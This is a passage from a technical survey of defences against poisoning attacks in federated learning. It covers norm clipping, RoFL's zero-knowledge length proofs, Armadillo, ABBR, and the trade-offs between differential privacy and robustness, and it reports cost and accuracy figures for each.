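| 20% | 1 in 37 | 1 in 160 | 1 in 2 million |
| 30% | 1 in 12 | 1 in 21 | 1 in 1,100 |

If 0.1% of clients are attackers and each round samples 50 clients, attackers would practically never be the majority in a round. The problem mainly affects smaller federations that sample a few clients at a time. Norm clipping limits the damage even if every client in the round is an attacker, because the average of updates with norm at most $M$ also has norm at most $M$.

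Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, combined clipping with a robust rule. Their method, Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, has a convergence proof that covers rounds with a majority of attackers. The server keeps an estimate $g$ of the average honest gradient. A typical round has four steps:

1. The server moves the model from $w_k$ to $w_{k+1}=w_k-\gamma g_k$, where γ is the step size.
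2. Each sampled client computes its gradient at both models and sends the difference.
3. The server clips each difference to the length $\lambda=\alpha\,\|w_{k+1}-w_k\|$. The multiplier α has nothing to do with the Dirichlet parameter.
4. The server combines the clipped differences with a robust rule and adds the result to $g$.

In occasional rounds, a larger group of clients sends full gradients, and the server combines them without clipping. The group must be large enough that the robust rule can withstand the number of attackers in it. With five attackers among 20 clients, for example, any group of 11 has an honest majority.

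The method can treat honest clients with unusual data better than ordinary clipping does. If $L$ limits how fast a client's gradient can change, an honest difference is at most $L$ times the distance the model has moved. One theorem sets the multiplier to $2L$, so the server never shortens an honest difference unless clients compress their messages. A hospital with rare data may have an unusual gradient, but that gradient need not change unusually fast. But the robust rule can still discount the hospital, and the proof leaves an error that grows with the honest variance. The server would also have to tune the multiplier, because it usually does not know $L$.

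#### Experiments with sampled clients

Malinovsky and colleagues trained a simple classifier with 15 honest clients and five attackers, all with the same data. The server sampled four clients per round and used a coordinate-wise median of small group averages. The attackers behaved honestly until they were a majority of the sampled clients, which would happen in about one round in 31, and then sent a vector meant to return the model to its starting point. The model remained stuck there without clipping but converged to the optimum with every clipping multiplier tested, though more slowly with some.

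They also trained a neural network on handwritten digits with unequal data, using a simpler method that has no proof. In this method, the server clips the difference between each client's momentum and the previous aggregate. Without clipping, no rule withstood the same attack. Under the other attacks, including ALIE, each rule did at least as well with clipping as without it.

The simpler method loses the advantage for clients with unusual data because it compares a client's update with the previous aggregate instead of the client's own earlier gradient. A client whose data is always unusual stays far from this reference, and the server clips its updates more and more as the model's steps become shorter and the threshold shrinks. Attackers can also predict the previous aggregate, as Özfatura and colleagues showed for centered clipping.

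### Length limits on hidden updates

An update can reveal details of a client's training data. Secure aggregation prevents this by revealing only the sum of the updates to the server. In a common design, clients add random numbers that cancel in the sum. If one client's update is 3 and another's is 5, they might send 3 + 812 and 5 − 812. The server can add these to get 8 but can't recover either update.

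When updates are encrypted, the server cannot clip them, and it cannot rely on clients to clip their own because an attacker would not comply. But a client can attach a zero-knowledge proof that its update's norm is within the limit, without revealing anything else about the update. Each client can do this separately, whereas Krum, the median and similar rules are harder to use because they depend on several clients' private updates at once. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) explain that a computation on hidden values must not take shortcuts that depend on those values, since this could reveal something about them. As a result, even sorting and finding medians require a lot of computation.

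RoFL, built by Lycklama and colleagues, limits the length of each client's update. Each client rounds its parameters to small integers and sends a cryptographic commitment to each one, which hides the value but prevents the client from changing it later. The server can add the commitments together, so it can still recover the sum of the clients' parameters. The client also commits to the square of each parameter and proves that the squares add up to no more than the squared limit.

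The client must also prove a limit on each parameter, because the cryptography uses arithmetic that wraps around to zero after a very large number. Without this limit, an attacker could choose values so large that their sum of squares wrapped around to a small number.

In RoFL, honest clients clip their own updates to a length limit before sending them, and the server discards any update that fails a proof that it is within the limit. In the five-update example with a limit of 1.12, D's client shortens its update to that length and the server discards E. The average is (0.75, 0.28), which is 0.22 from the honest mean, compared with 0.46 for norm clipping at the same threshold. RoFL loses this advantage if the attacker also keeps to the limit.

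#### The cost of the proofs

For a model with 262,000 parameters, creating the proof took 157 seconds on a fast machine and 514 on a slow one. Each client uploaded 75 megabytes per round, 72 times as much as without encryption. Lycklama and colleagues also trained four complete models with 48 clients. The table shows the time per round and the final accuracy. Asterisks mark extrapolated times.

| Model | Secure aggregation alone | Full length proof | Length proof on compressed updates | Limit per parameter, random checks |
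|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 19,000 parameters | 2 s, 99% | 131 s, 99% | 26 s, 97% | 20 s, 99% |
| CIFAR-10, 62,000 | 2 s, 61% | 280 s, 60% | 53 s, 58% | 38 s, 60% |
| CIFAR-10, 273,000 | 21 s, 86% | 2,250 s*, 85% | 208 s, 82% | 131 s, 85% |
| Shakespeare text, 818,000 | 881 s, 57% | 5,623 s*, 57% | – | 1,114 s, 57% |

Compression makes the length proof much faster but lowers accuracy by two to four points compared with secure aggregation alone. Random checks save time without that loss, but they work only for a limit on each parameter. If at least 0.5% of the parameters break the limit, checking about 3,700 parameters at random will almost certainly catch one that does, whatever the size of the model. An attacker who breaks the limit in fewer places is more likely to escape detection. A limit on each parameter also restricts the update's overall length only loosely. With 273,000 parameters,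 an update that stays within the limit can be more than 500 times as long as the limit on a single parameter.

The computation and upload required for a full proof grow in proportion to the number of parameters. At the same rate, each client would need almost two hours of computation and about three gigabytes of upload per round for an image classifier with 11 million parameters. RoFL therefore seems practical only for small models unless clients compress their updates.

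A client can also disrupt RoFL by sending inconsistent random masks, which forces the server to abandon the round. Armadillo, a newer system from Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), lets the server finish the sum despite such clients. Combined with length proofs, it restricts attackers to updates within the limit. It needs three exchanges of messages, whereas the best earlier system with this property needed 9 to 13 for 1,000 clients. Fewer exchanges save time because the server must wait for slow devices in each one. Its test settings assume that attackers make up at most 5% of clients.

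### Filters on hidden updates

Excluding clients by comparing their updates is possible under encryption, but it usually needs more computation or more trust. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* by Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) describes ABBR, in which each client splits its model into two random-looking parts and sends one to each of two servers. Neither part reveals the model, but the servers can work together to compute the distances between clients' models.

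Calculating these distances is slow. An encrypted version of FLAME took 14,840 seconds, about four hours, for one round with 32 clients and 11 million parameters. ABBR first reduces each model to about 2,300 numbers with a random projection that approximately preserves distances, which cut the time for the same round to 133 seconds. Zhang, Fang and colleagues report that the protection was almost the same as without the projection.

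The projected distances are slightly wrong, so the filter may miss some attackers. ABBR therefore clips the updates that pass, shortening any update longer than the median to the length of the shortest update in the round. This is harsher than FLAME's clipping, which shortens long updates only to the median.

An attacker can also easily manipulate the shortest length. In the five-update example, D would shrink from length 2 to length 1 if it passed the filter. If the attacker sent a vector of zeros, the shortest length would be zero and D would lose all its influence. ABBR's rescaling could therefore in effect exclude honest clients with long updates, even after its filter had accepted them.

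The two servers must not collude. Lycklama and colleagues report from conversations with industry that organisations have struggled to set this up. Length proofs work with a single server, so norm clipping is easier to deploy under secure aggregation.

Another kind of proof protects clients from a dishonest server. In the system by Lesaignoux and colleagues, the server proves that it has excluded updates according to a published rule, without showing outsiders the updates or which ones it excluded. The rule compares each update's direction with that of the sum of all updates. Accuracy fell by less than 4% on average under the attacks tested, and the proofs took minutes. The server still sees every update, so the system does not replace secure aggregation.

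### Clipping for privacy and for robustness

Differential privacy requires clipping, so a service that uses it already limits how much each client can contribute, as long as attackers cannot skip the clipping. The goals of privacy and robustness can still conflict. A lower clipping threshold reduces the noise that privacy requires, but it also shortens more honest updates.

Noise also helps attackers hide. In *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*, Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026) studied the case in which each client adds noise before sending its update. This makes honest updates differ more from one another, so a robust rule has more trouble recognising malicious ones. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the error that remains in their bound depends on

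$$R=\frac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon\sqrt{n-f}}+\frac{\sqrt{\kappa d}}{\varepsilon}+\sqrt\kappa ,$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters, $n-f$ the number of honest clients and κ the robustness constant of the aggregation rule. A smaller ε means stronger privacy and more noise. The three terms come from the noise, from noise and attackers together, and from the attackers.

Adding honest clients reduces the noise term because independent noise cancels in an average, but it does not reduce the combined term if the share of attackers stays the same. With 100 honest clients and 25 attackers, κ is at least 0.33, so the combined term is almost six times the noise term. A trusted server that adds noise only after combining the updates should largely avoid this problem, since the noise would not increase the differences between clients' updates.

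Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues propose a method that builds on Clip21, which later restores what clipping removes. The method therefore uses clipping only for privacy and relies on a robust rule at the server for protection against poisoning. It turns clipping off when there is no privacy noise.

The tests used handwritten digits and 20 honest clients. The attackers either flipped labels or sent the average of the honest updates with its sign reversed and multiplied by ten. The method matched or exceeded the accuracy of two alternatives at every privacy level, from ε = 3 to ε = 23. The honest clients had equal amounts of data, and no test included a federation in which one client held rare data.
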